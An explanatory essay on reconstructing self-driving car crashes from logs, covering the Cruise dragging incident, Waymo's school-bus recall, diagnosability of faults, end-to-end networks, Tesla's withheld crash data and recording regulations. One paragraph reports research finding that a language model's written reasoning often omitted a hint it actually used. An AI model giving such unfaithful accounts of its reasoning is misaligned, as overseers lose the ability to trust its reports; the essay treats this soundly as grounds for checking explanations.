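Video settled the first part of the dispute within minutes, because it showed the Nissan hitting the pedestrian first. But the longest video that Cruise had that night lasted 14 seconds and did not show the Cruise car's second movement. As evidence, the video ended in `$`, with what followed unobserved. The draft note instead recorded `(car stopped, 1, infinitum)`, as if the car had stayed stopped.

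Other records already contradicted the note. A contractor at the scene had photographed a trail of blood along the car's path, and staff at the remote assistance centre in Arizona had seen the car pulling over. At 3:45 a.m. an engineer who had looked at the centre's data told colleagues that the car had moved. A 45-second video of the whole event, from nine cameras, had been ready since 2:14 a.m., but Cruise's system notified nobody until 6:28.

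That left the question of why the car moved. The software had reached several conclusions that other records contradicted:

| Question | What the software recorded | What corrected it |
|---|---|---|
| Where on the car was the impact? | On the side | Camera images, which showed that the front bumper hit her |
| Was anyone underneath? | No tracked object there | The left-side camera, which showed her feet and lower legs until the final stop |
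| Was the car already in a suitable place to stop? | No | Its actual position in the outermost lane, whose edge the map had mislabelled |

The software judged where an impact had occurred from the object's last tracked position. Just before the collision, the car's lidars detected only the woman's raised leg, bent out towards the next lane, so the software placed her beside the car. It therefore chose to pull over into the outermost lane instead of making the emergency stop it would have made for a front impact. Because of the map error, it didn't count the car's current position as being in that lane.

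The first stop lasted only about 0.05 seconds, so an event data recorder that samples twice a second could easily have missed it and shown one continuous movement. The car's wheel sensors recorded much more, but the software also misread their data, in effect treating the woman under the car as a problem with the wheels. Her body resisted the car's motion, which triggered the traction control 3.8 seconds after the impact. Two seconds later, a mismatch between the wheels put the system into a degraded state, and the car came to rest 8.8 seconds after the impact.

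Exponent found no hardware failure or software fault that could have contributed, so the software seems to have worked as its engineers wrote it. Exponent also ruled out an explanation that looks plausible from the logs, that the pullover happened because the system's label for the woman flickered, as in Tempe. Ruling this out required a description of the system's rules for responding to a collision, which treated every object other than a vehicle as a possible person, whatever its label.

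Exponent calls the mistaken classification of the crash as a side impact the root cause and the map error a contributing factor. The two look equal under the counterfactual test, since correcting either would apparently have kept the car in place.

### Could the Cruise car have avoided her?

The woman landed in the Cruise car's lane about 0.78 seconds before it hit her, and the car sent its first braking command 0.25 seconds before impact. According to Exponent, a command sent when she landed would have avoided contact. Koopman (2024), in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, stresses that the car was therefore physically able to stop in time. To do so, its software would have had to respond the instant she landed.

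The case for an earlier response is better. The Nissan hit her 2.9 seconds before the Cruise car did, in full view of the Cruise car's cameras. A system that treated that collision as a reason to brake would have had about two seconds to spare. Exponent concludes that the second collision "may not have been avoidable" even if the system had reacted to the first, which is hard to reconcile with its own figure of 0.78 seconds. The explanation may be in the parts of the analysis that the published version leaves out.

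Exponent's comparison with a human driver has a similar weakness. It adds 1.1 to 1.2 seconds of braking to a response time of 2 to 3 seconds and finds that the total exceeds the 2.9 seconds available. But a driver only has to start braking early enough, and doesn't have to finish within the 2.9 seconds. Based on the 0.78-second figure, a driver who responded to the Nissan's collision in 2 seconds would just have avoided the woman, while one who took 3 seconds would have hit her. Most drivers in that range would still have hit her, but the margin is smaller than the sum suggests.

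Koopman also notes that the woman had first walked across the Cruise car's own lane. In the 2.6 seconds she took to cross it, the car sped up by about 8 mph because it predicted that she would be gone when it arrived. Later, 4.8 seconds before the impact, the car's predicted paths for her and the Nissan were consistent with a collision between them, but the software checked those paths only for conflicts with the car's own path.

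Koopman worked from the same published documents, so his analysis does not independently confirm Exponent's timeline. He asks what a cautious driver would have done earlier, and that question makes different log entries seem important. He also advises readers to assume that the reports present Cruise as favourably as possible.

Exponent's engineers spent several days at Cruise, reviewing the perception, prediction and planning data frame by frame in Webviz, Cruise's data viewer. They also interviewed Cruise's staff and read the company's analysis of the cause. They relied on data from Cruise and say they can't guarantee it was accurate or complete.

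### Waymo and the school buses: does the repair work?

If an explanation of a software fault is right, correcting the fault should stop the failure. Neither Uber nor Cruise properly tested its repairs this way on the road. Uber resumed testing on a one-mile loop at no more than 25 mph, compared with 45 mph in Tempe, and Cruise had already suspended its driverless service in California when it recalled 950 cars. Waymo's repairs did get a road test, because its cars kept encountering school buses.

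Every US state requires drivers to stop for a school bus that is loading or unloading children on a two-lane road without a median, according to Education Week (2026). The rules for wider roads vary. NHTSA opened an investigation on 17 October 2025, after media reports of a violation (*Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus*, 2025). That first incident was in Georgia, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025). The school district in Austin, Texas, later documented 19 violations, and Atlanta's schools recorded six.

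The cars might have failed to recognise the buses, failed to notice their flashing lights, or applied the wrong rule for the road. Waymo gave a different explanation in the recall report it filed in December, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). Cars that had stopped, or were stopping, would set off again before the bus had switched off its lights or pulled in its stop arm. The report connects this with features meant to keep Waymo's cars from holding up vehicles that have priority. As an observation sequence, the defect is:

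`$ (bus signals on and car stopping or stopped, 1, infinitum)(bus signals on and car driving on, 1, infinitum) $`

Waymo said that every affected car had the corrected software by 17 November 2025. It considered the fix sufficient and declined a request from the Texas authorities to suspend service in school districts. If the fix was sufficient, the sequence should not have occurred again after 17 November.

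Austin's cameras recorded another incident on 19 December, when a Waymo car drove through the opposing lane while a child prepared to cross to a waiting bus. The NTSB opened its own investigation after further incidents in January 2026, and Audacy's *NTSB investigating another event involving a Waymo vehicle* reports one more incident on 25 March.

On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query, an inquiry into whether a recall worked. The query covers 2,895 cars, and The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query* gives its number as RQ26006. According to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026), NHTSA said that most of the incidents came after the fix, and that it would assess the fix and determine what caused the later incidents.

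### What a failed repair can mean

Incidents after a repair contradict a bundle of claims: that the explanation was right, that it was the only cause, that the new software corrected it, and that the cars were running that software. Any one of these could be false, and the logs of the later incidents should help to tell which:

| Reading | What the logs of the later incidents would show |
|---|---|
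| Some cars never got the fix | An old software version |
| The fix didn't correct the fault | The new version, with the same feature making the car set off |
| Another fault has the same effect | The new version, with that feature playing no part |
| A person gave the car wrong information | A question to a remote assistant and a wrong answer, just before the car sets off |

The last reading fits at least one incident. The Star's *NTSB says Waymo robotaxis illegally passed stopped school buses in new incidents* (2026) reports that a Waymo car in Austin stopped for a bus in January. Other vehicles then drove past the bus, which prompted the car to ask a remote assistant whether this was a school bus with active signals. The assistant said no, and the car went ahead.

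The assistant's mistake doesn't fully clear the software, because the car had already stopped correctly and then asked for a second opinion when other drivers passed illegally. Their passing was a poor reason to doubt the stop in Austin, where School Bus Fleet reports thousands of illegal passes in the same school year, the vast majority by human drivers. Fixing the software that makes a car set off on its own would not prevent this kind of failure, though Waymo's explanation could still be right about the earlier ones.

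The count of incidents is weaker evidence than it may seem. If the reports mostly begin with the 2025 school year, they cover about three months of school before the fix and about nine after it. Without any improvement, we would expect three-quarters of the incidents to come after the fix. Even if the fix had cut the rate by 60%, slightly more than half would still come after it. The number of cars seems to have changed little, since the recall covered 3,067, but people may report more incidents once regulators and journalists are paying attention.

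Most of the incidents came after the fix, which shows that it didn't end the problem, but not that it had no effect. The prediction was that these cars would stay stopped, not just that they would set off less often. Koopman had already judged early in the year, in *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, that the recall had not fully solved the problem.

A successful repair would also have been ambiguous. If Waymo had made its cars wait much longer behind every large yellow vehicle, the violations might have stopped whatever their cause. Similarly, ROCAS, the replay tool, stopped a car from braking at the wrong traffic light by making it less sensitive to all traffic lights. A repair tests an explanation well only if it changes the proposed cause and little else.

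Neither agency has published a cause for the later incidents. The NTSB said in its preliminary account that all aspects of the January incident and similar ones remained under investigation, with Waymo and the Austin school district as parties. Koopman expected a final report to take 12 to 24 months, which would be early 2027 at the soonest. NHTSA gathers much of its evidence by requesting it from the company. In a letter to Waymo, *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025), the agency said it wanted to establish the scope of the problem and identify similar incidents.

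### Where automated checks would have helped

The published reports on these cases describe no automated search through rival explanations. Software displayed the data, computed stopping distances and, in the Tempe case, simulated alternatives. People proposed the explanations and decided which ones the records ruled out. The NTSB listed the factors it had excluded, including the car's mechanical condition and the operator's training. This resembles Gladyshev's method, but nobody wrote a system model and searched every run.

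ACAV compares a car's predictions with later frames of the same recording. It could probably have flagged Uber's wrong path predictions in seconds, because Uber's software recorded the woman's position even while it mislabelled her. It would have done much worse in the San Francisco crash, where Exponent's engineers found the pedestrian in the camera images but the software's messages contained no tracked pedestrian after the impact.

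Automated checking would suit the school bus cases best, because they require counting many similar events rather than explaining a single one. An engineer could write a rule in signal temporal logic requiring a car that has stopped for a school bus to remain still while the bus is stopped with its signals on. Waymo could apply the rule to every recorded encounter before and after 17 November 2025, including those in which the car behaved correctly. This would give a failure rate for each period, which a list of reported violations can't. Somebody would still have to check a sample against the camera images, because the check would find no violation if the car missed the flashing lights.

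## What can a reconstruction from logs not settle?

Waymo attributed the school bus incidents to software features that made its cars set off again too early. In one later incident, a remote assistant wrongly told the car that the bus had no active signals. An engineer could have checked a whole list of software faults against the logs without considering the assistant's mistake.

### Explanations nobody wrote down

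Ruling out other explanations supports the one that remains only if the list of candidates was complete. Gladyshev's search helps because it considers every run that the model allows. In the seven-step crash, it found four explanations that fit the evidence, none of which was on the engineers' original list. But the model includes only the faults its builders thought to include, so an error in the model can make the search miss the true cause, just as a short list can.

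Investigators can partly avoid the problem by asking questions whose answers cover every possibility, such as whether perception had listed an object by step 3 or whether a brake command went out before step 7. If the logs rule out one answer, the other must be true, whether or not anyone has thought of a cause. In the seven-step crash, the logs show that the failure occurred between the obstacle list and the brake command. That would still be true if the cause were an overloaded processor, which nobody suggested. Engineers then know which part to examine, though not what caused the failure.

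Investigators can also roughly estimate how many explanations are missing. Suppose one team lists eight possible causes and another team, working separately, lists six, with four appearing on both lists. The second team found half of the first team's causes, so its six are probably about half of all the causes, which suggests a total of 12. Together the teams have listed ten, so about two are missing. Software engineers use the same calculation to estimate how many bugs a code inspection missed.

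The estimate is probably too low, because both teams will think of the obvious causes and overlook the strange ones. The underestimate would be worse if both teams were copies of one language model. The estimate is also only a count of causes, and doesn't give the chance that one of the missing causes is the true one.

### Faults that leave the same record

Even a complete list may contain explanations that no log could tell apart. In 1995, Meera Sampath and colleagues, who worked on automatic control, gave this problem a precise definition in *Diagnosability of Discrete-Event Systems*. They assumed that a system's sensors record some events and miss others, including the faults themselves. A fault is diagnosable if, within some fixed number of events after it happens, the record always proves that it happened. In symbols, let *s* be any history that ends in the fault *f*, and let *t* be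 any continuation of at least *n* events. Let *R* be the operation that removes every unrecorded event from a history. The fault is diagnosable if some *n* exists for which this always holds:

`if R(u) = R(st), then u contains f`

Here *u* is any history the system could have followed. In other words, every history that leaves the same record must include the fault.

The seven-step crash fails this test. In E1, the planner holds back the commands due in steps 5 and 6. If the car had missed the person and driven on, the commands would have gone out from step 7. In E4, the tracker restarts twice, the track settles in step 6, and the commands also go out from step 7. The perception log, the network log and the brake sensor would match between E1 and E4 in every later step too. So neither a hold nor a restart is diagnosable from those logs, however long the recording continues.

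What would help is the track number that the perception log left out. With it, the four explanations would look like this (leaving out restarts after step 5):

| Explanation | Track number in steps 3 to 7 | What the planner's log would show |
|---|---|---|
| E1 | 1, 1, 1, 1, 1 | Hold from step 5 |
| E2 | 1, 2, 2, 2, 2 | Hold from step 6 |
| E3 | 1, 1, 2, 2, 2 | Hold from step 5 |
| E4 | 1, 2, 3, 3, 3 | No hold |

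Investigators can use the track number to diagnose holds as well as restarts. Once they know when each track settled, they can work out when a command was due. If that command was never sent, there was a hold.

Engineers can check before a crash whether the logs would show that a fault had occurred. Sampath and colleagues' test builds a state machine, called a diagnoser, that follows the recorded events and tracks every state the system could be in and whether a fault could have led there. If the diagnoser can run forever without determining whether the fault occurred, the fault isn't diagnosable. A later test, which needs less computation, runs two copies of the model side by side, one with the fault and one without, and requires both to produce the same record. If the pair can continue indefinitely, no investigator could tell from the record whether the fault occurred. The paired model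 has roughly the square of the original number of states, so this test works for a chain from detection to braking but not for a whole driving system.

Crashes are harder than the definition suggests, because it allows the proof to arrive late and assumes that the system keeps running. Without further faults, E2 would have differed from the other three in step 7, when its hold would still have been blocking commands, but the network log doesn't cover that step. Crash investigators need to know whether they can tell two faults apart using data recorded before the impact, or before the recorder loses power.

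This suggests listing the rival explanations before choosing what to record, then adding the smallest signal that distinguishes them. A four-byte track number for each of 100 objects, recorded ten times a second, takes 4 kilobytes a second. The sample Apollo recording described earlier takes about 3.4 megabytes a second, so the track numbers would add about 0.1 percent. The raw sensor data and a copy of the exact software are a useful backup, because engineers can use them to recompute a signal that nobody saved, to the extent that a replay matches the original drive.

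### Driving systems without modules

Most of the tests described so far compare messages between modules. An end-to-end driving system replaces some or all of the modules with one neural network, trained to turn camera images directly into a path or into steering and speed commands. The network represents information internally as long lists of numbers with no assigned meanings, so there may be no obstacle list to compare with the images.

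Three of the five explanations for the Santa Monica collision were late detection, a wrong forecast and slow planning. In an end-to-end system, all three would leave the same record, a late command after clear images, and they might not be separate events inside the network. Investigators could still tell a late command from weak brakes and estimate from the images whether the car had room to stop.

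Modular systems already have a milder form of this problem. The Tempe logs show that Uber's software changed the woman's label from "vehicle" to "other" to "bicycle", but they don't show what about her appearance or movement led to each label.

Some developers keep part of the old structure. Waymo said in December 2025 that it trains its main driving model end to end but still has it output objects and road features, partly so that separate software can check the driving. Others have the network produce explanations. Nvidia's *Alpamayo-R1*, from October 2025, writes a short chain of reasoning along with each planned path. Its researchers reported that further training made the reasoning 37% more consistent with the driving.

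Checking that a network's explanation is consistent with the logs is useful, but it doesn't show that the stated reason was the real one. The explanation could be that the car is slowing for a cyclist when the network is responding to the painted bicycle lane. In 2025, Anthropic researchers studied this problem in language models by adding hints to test questions. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet used a hint to reach its answer, its written reasoning mentioned the hint only about a quarter of the time. That model is old by now and doesn't drive cars, but the result is a good reason to check a network's explanation of its own behavior before accepting it.

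An investigator can treat the written reasoning as testimony, with its own observation sequence and credibility weight, and test it by replay. If the reasoning gives a cyclist as the cause of a slowdown, engineers can edit the cyclist out of the images and run the network again. If the car still slows, the cyclist wasn't necessary for the slowdown. ROCAS did this kind of test when it removed the red truck from LAV's view. Removing a cyclist from camera images is harder than deleting an entry from an obstacle list, because the edit can leave odd-looking pixels that the network may respond to.

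Researchers also train small networks, called probes, to detect objects from the main network's internal values. If a probe succeeds, the information was present, but the driving may not have depended on it. So for an end-to-end system, the raw images and the exact version of the network are probably the most valuable things to preserve, because nobody can rerun the decision without both.

### When the maker holds the data

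Sometimes the evidence exists but the investigator can't get it. On 25 April 2019, a Tesla Model S using Autopilot, a driver-assistance system that requires supervision, went through an intersection in Key Largo, Florida, at about 62 mph after its driver bent down to look for his phone. The car hit a parked SUV and then two people, killing 22-year-old Naibel Benavides Leon and severely injuring her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

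After a crash, a Tesla's computer packs its data into a file called a snapshot and sends it to the company, where staff can turn it into a video of what the system detected and planned. The plaintiffs began asking for this evidence in May 2023. According to the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida's *Sealed Order on Motion for Rule 37 Sanctions* (2025), Tesla found the front camera's video and some diagnostic logs, but no snapshot. It searched its servers for the ID numbers of the car's computer and the trip, found no match, and concluded that the car had never sent the file.

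An empty search result fits that explanation, but the result would be the same if the car had sent the snapshot and someone or something had later removed it from the index. Only a source outside Tesla's index could distinguish between the two explanations.

The Florida Highway Patrol still had the car's computers. The plaintiffs obtained them in August 2024 and hired a hacker known online as greentheonly. Thadani and Siddiqui report in *Tesla said it didn’t have key data in a fatal crash* that Tesla proposed switching on the Autopilot computer to see what it held. The hacker strongly objected, because starting the computer can launch updates that endanger old data. He worked from a copy of its contents instead. Within minutes he found the data, marked for deletion, and confirmation that Tesla had received the snapshot moments after the crash.

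In Mayer's general version of this precaution, investigators should prefer the least intrusive method that can answer the question and set a limit on how much the examination may change the source. The choice isn't always obvious, because disconnecting a car from its networks can prevent someone from wiping it remotely but can also interrupt logging.

Tesla then admitted that it had held the data from the start. Thadani and Siddiqui cite testimony from a software engineer and manager on the Autopilot team that somebody at the company had probably taken "affirmative action to delete" its central copy. Judge Beth Bloom found too little evidence that Tesla meant to withhold or destroy anything. She called its failure to find the data negligent but refused to decide the case against Tesla on that ground, and ordered it to pay the plaintiffs' costs for recovering and testing the snapshot. The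 logs eventually showed that Tesla had the file, but not why it went missing.

The recovery depended partly on luck, since the police had kept the computers for more than five years. In Insurance Journal's *Digging Into Tesla's Liability in Crash Case* (2025), Koopman describes a memory card behind the dashboard that can hold data going back to the day of purchase. The data is in a proprietary format and is hard to extract. He advises anyone involved in a serious Tesla crash to make sure nobody touches the computer. Greentheonly says he couldn't recover the data from a similar crash today because Tesla has tightened access.

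Mokhov anticipated part of this in 2009 when he proposed that cars send a copy of their logs elsewhere in case a crash destroyed the original. He suggested storing the copy with the company that provides the car's GPS or cellular service. He also proposed certified recording units, but he would let manufacturers check them instead of an outside agency, which seems to defeat the purpose of certification.

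Outside certification wouldn't have solved the problem in Florida, though, because the car recorded and sent the snapshot correctly. The failure came later, on Tesla's servers. A second copy held by someone other than Tesla would have been more useful. Mokhov left open who should control such data and when it should expire.

### Why companies keep crash data to themselves

Companies have reasons besides lawsuits to keep crash data secret. For *My Precious Crash Data* (2025), Sandhaus, Hwang and colleagues interviewed 12 people during 2023 from 12 organisations, mostly companies, that work on automated driving. The interviewees agreed that sharing crash and near-crash data would be useful, but they worried most that it would reveal what their companies knew. They didn't see privacy as a serious obstacle, since most of them already blurred faces.

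The recordings a company chooses to keep show which situations it considers dangerous. For example, one engineer's team used images of a person lying on the ground to find crashes involving cyclists and motorcyclists. The format of the data can reveal how the sensors and machine learning work, including unreleased prototypes. The data also shows where the software fails and may raise questions about legal liability. But an investigator needs much of the same information to test an explanation.

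The study is small. The researchers recruited people through their own professional networks and asked them about sharing data with the wider research and design community, which is easier to refuse than an official investigation. Still, the study helps explain why Feng and colleagues had no real crashes to test ROCAS on.

Sandhaus and colleagues suggest shared virtual platforms that reproduce dangerous road situations without exposing a company's models. Other companies could then test their own software on the situation that caused a crash, which would help prevent similar crashes. But the platforms wouldn't let an outsider check what the original car's modules did, because that requires someone to have a right to the recording itself.

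### What the recording rules require

Governments have approached this in different ways, and some rules cover only reporting, with no requirement to record anything:

| Where | Rule | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Event data recorder rule | Sets what a recorder must store, but doesn't oblige a carmaker to fit one |
| United States | Standing General Order, first issued in 2021 | Companies must report certain crashes to NHTSA |
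| California | Law on driverless vehicles | A car must keep sensor data from at least 30 seconds before a collision, in read-only form, for three years |
| European Union | Vehicle safety rules | New cars need event data recorders, and fully automated vehicles must also log events such as emergency manoeuvres |
| China | National standard GB 44497-2024 | Vehicles with automated driving need a dedicated data recorder, starting with new models in 2026 |
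| UN vehicle forum | Regulation No. 185 and Global Technical Regulation No. 26, agreed in June 2026 | Driverless vehicles need a data storage system for automated driving |

The reports filed with NHTSA are useful for counting crashes but not for reconstructing them. *Data-Driven Analysis of Crash Patterns in SAE Level 2 and Level 4* (2025) uses 2,703 records with up to 137 fields each, such as which part of the car was damaged, what the other vehicle was doing and whether an airbag opened. California's crash forms are also mostly text. According to Sandhaus and colleagues, Europe's event data recorders don't capture the location, trajectory or time of a crash, and the recorders' data will be available only by court order.

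The UN rules are the most ambitious attempt at a common standard. Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026) dates their adoption to 24 June. The rules come in two texts because countries belong to two agreements. Regulation No. 185 is for countries such as Japan, the UK and the EU's members, which approve vehicles before sale and recognise each other's approvals. The Global Technical Regulation also covers the United States and China, which must write its requirements into their own law before they bind carmakers. That can take years, and a government may decide against it.

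According to UN News (2026), the vehicles must record safety-relevant data and make it available for oversight. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), an April correction to the draft made camera images mandatory from seven seconds before a triggering event to seven seconds after it. GlobalAutoRegs also notes that the working group amended the data recording clauses again before the vote, so the final figures may differ.

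Seven seconds of images would have covered the approach in Tempe, where radar first detected the woman 5.6 seconds before the impact. In San Francisco, images triggered by the impact alone would have ended while the Cruise car was still dragging the woman, because it came to rest 8.8 seconds after hitting her. Anyone who assumed the event ended with the recording would have repeated the mistake in Cruise's first note to reporters.

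GlobalAutoRegs' *Event Data Recorders/Data Storage Systems for Automated Driving* (2026) reports that, in February 2026, the group responsible for recorders hadn't agreed on fire-resistant storage. A fire after a severe crash could therefore destroy the only copy of the data in the car. The group did agree on definitions for detected objects, which should help with modular systems, but an end-to-end network that keeps no list of objects may have no such data to record.

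A recording rule also doesn't guarantee that anyone outside the manufacturer can interpret the data. In Florida, the plaintiffs needed a specialist who had spent years taking Tesla computers apart. A rule would help investigators more if it also required a published data format and a way to read the recorder without the manufacturer's help.

### Why the company built it that way

The Florida snapshot settled several facts. In a video the plaintiffs made from it, the car detects a vehicle about 170 feet ahead and a pedestrian about 116 feet ahead, and plans a path through the place where the couple stood. At 62 mph, the car would cover those distances in 1.9 and 1.3 seconds. The plaintiffs also argued that the car's radar had detected the SUV from more than 350 feet away, or about 3.8 seconds at that speed.

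The two sides still drew opposite conclusions. Tesla's lawyer told the jury that the driver would have had plenty of time if he had been watching the road. The plaintiffs' lawyer said that the car had failed to warn him that the road was ending. Both claims could be true. The jury found Tesla 33% responsible and returned a $243 million verdict. Judge Bloom upheld it in February 2026, according to Insurance Journal (2026), and Tesla has appealed.

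Part of the dispute was whether Tesla should have let drivers use Autopilot on that kind of road. A log can show that Autopilot was on, but not whether it was reasonable to allow it there.

Nancy Leveson, an MIT engineer who studies accidents in complex systems, thinks investigations often go wrong by looking for a root cause. Her 2011 book *Engineering a Safer World* argues that a chain of events has no natural beginning. Investigators can always ask what led to the earliest event, and they tend to stop when they reach something familiar, something they know how to fix, or a person they can blame. They may also stop because they run out of information. A log makes it easy to stop, because it begins at a definite moment and contains only what its designers chose to record.

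Leveson also argues that accidents can happen without any component failing. In the San Francisco crash, Exponent found no contributing hardware failure or software fault, yet the car drove on with a woman underneath it. Finding no fault therefore doesn't show that the system was safe. Leveson instead treats safety as a problem of control, so investigators ask which people, organisations and machines were supposed to keep the system within safe limits, what model of the situation each was using at the time, and why their controls didn't work.

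The Tempe inquiry went some way in this direction. The NTSB named the operator's inattention as the probable cause, which is the sort of stopping point that Leveson warns about, but its report also examined how Uber ran its test programme. The logs had already raised several of the questions:

| What the recordings showed | The question it raised | What the NTSB learned about Uber |
|---|---|---|
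| The software never labelled the woman a pedestrian | Why not? | The design made no allowance for pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk |
| The operator looked down for long periods | Would anyone have noticed on earlier trips? | Supervisors could review video of the operators but rarely did |
| Only one operator was in the car | Was that normal? | Uber had stopped using a second operator about five months earlier |

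The best reason to start with the logs, even when the real problem is organisational, is that they narrow the inquiry. Investigators used the recordings to identify specific decisions to ask about, and in each case they found the answer in documents and interviews. A general inquiry into Uber's management could have gone on for a long time without finding anything relevant to this crash.

The NTSB also found that Uber's self-driving group had no safety division and no formal safety plan, and that Arizona had done too little to oversee the testing. Nothing in the logs from the last 5.6 seconds before the crash points to either finding. Investigators looked into these issues because their job includes asking about safety management. A tool that only traces a recording back to a line of code would not examine them.

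An inquiry this wide can trace almost any crash back to a manager, a budget and a regulator, and a report that treats them all as equal causes doesn't help anyone decide what to change first. The counterfactual test is still useful. A second operator might well have been watching the road, so the staffing decision probably mattered. It's much harder to say whether a safety division would have prevented this crash.

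Investigators can test some claims about a company as they would claims about a car, but motives are harder to test. If managers say they reviewed operators' videos every week, the video system may have a record of who opened which file, and `(no video opened, 20, 0)` in steps of a week would contradict them. A staffing record can show that Uber removed the second operator, but the removal is consistent with both a wish to save money and a sincere belief that one operator was enough.
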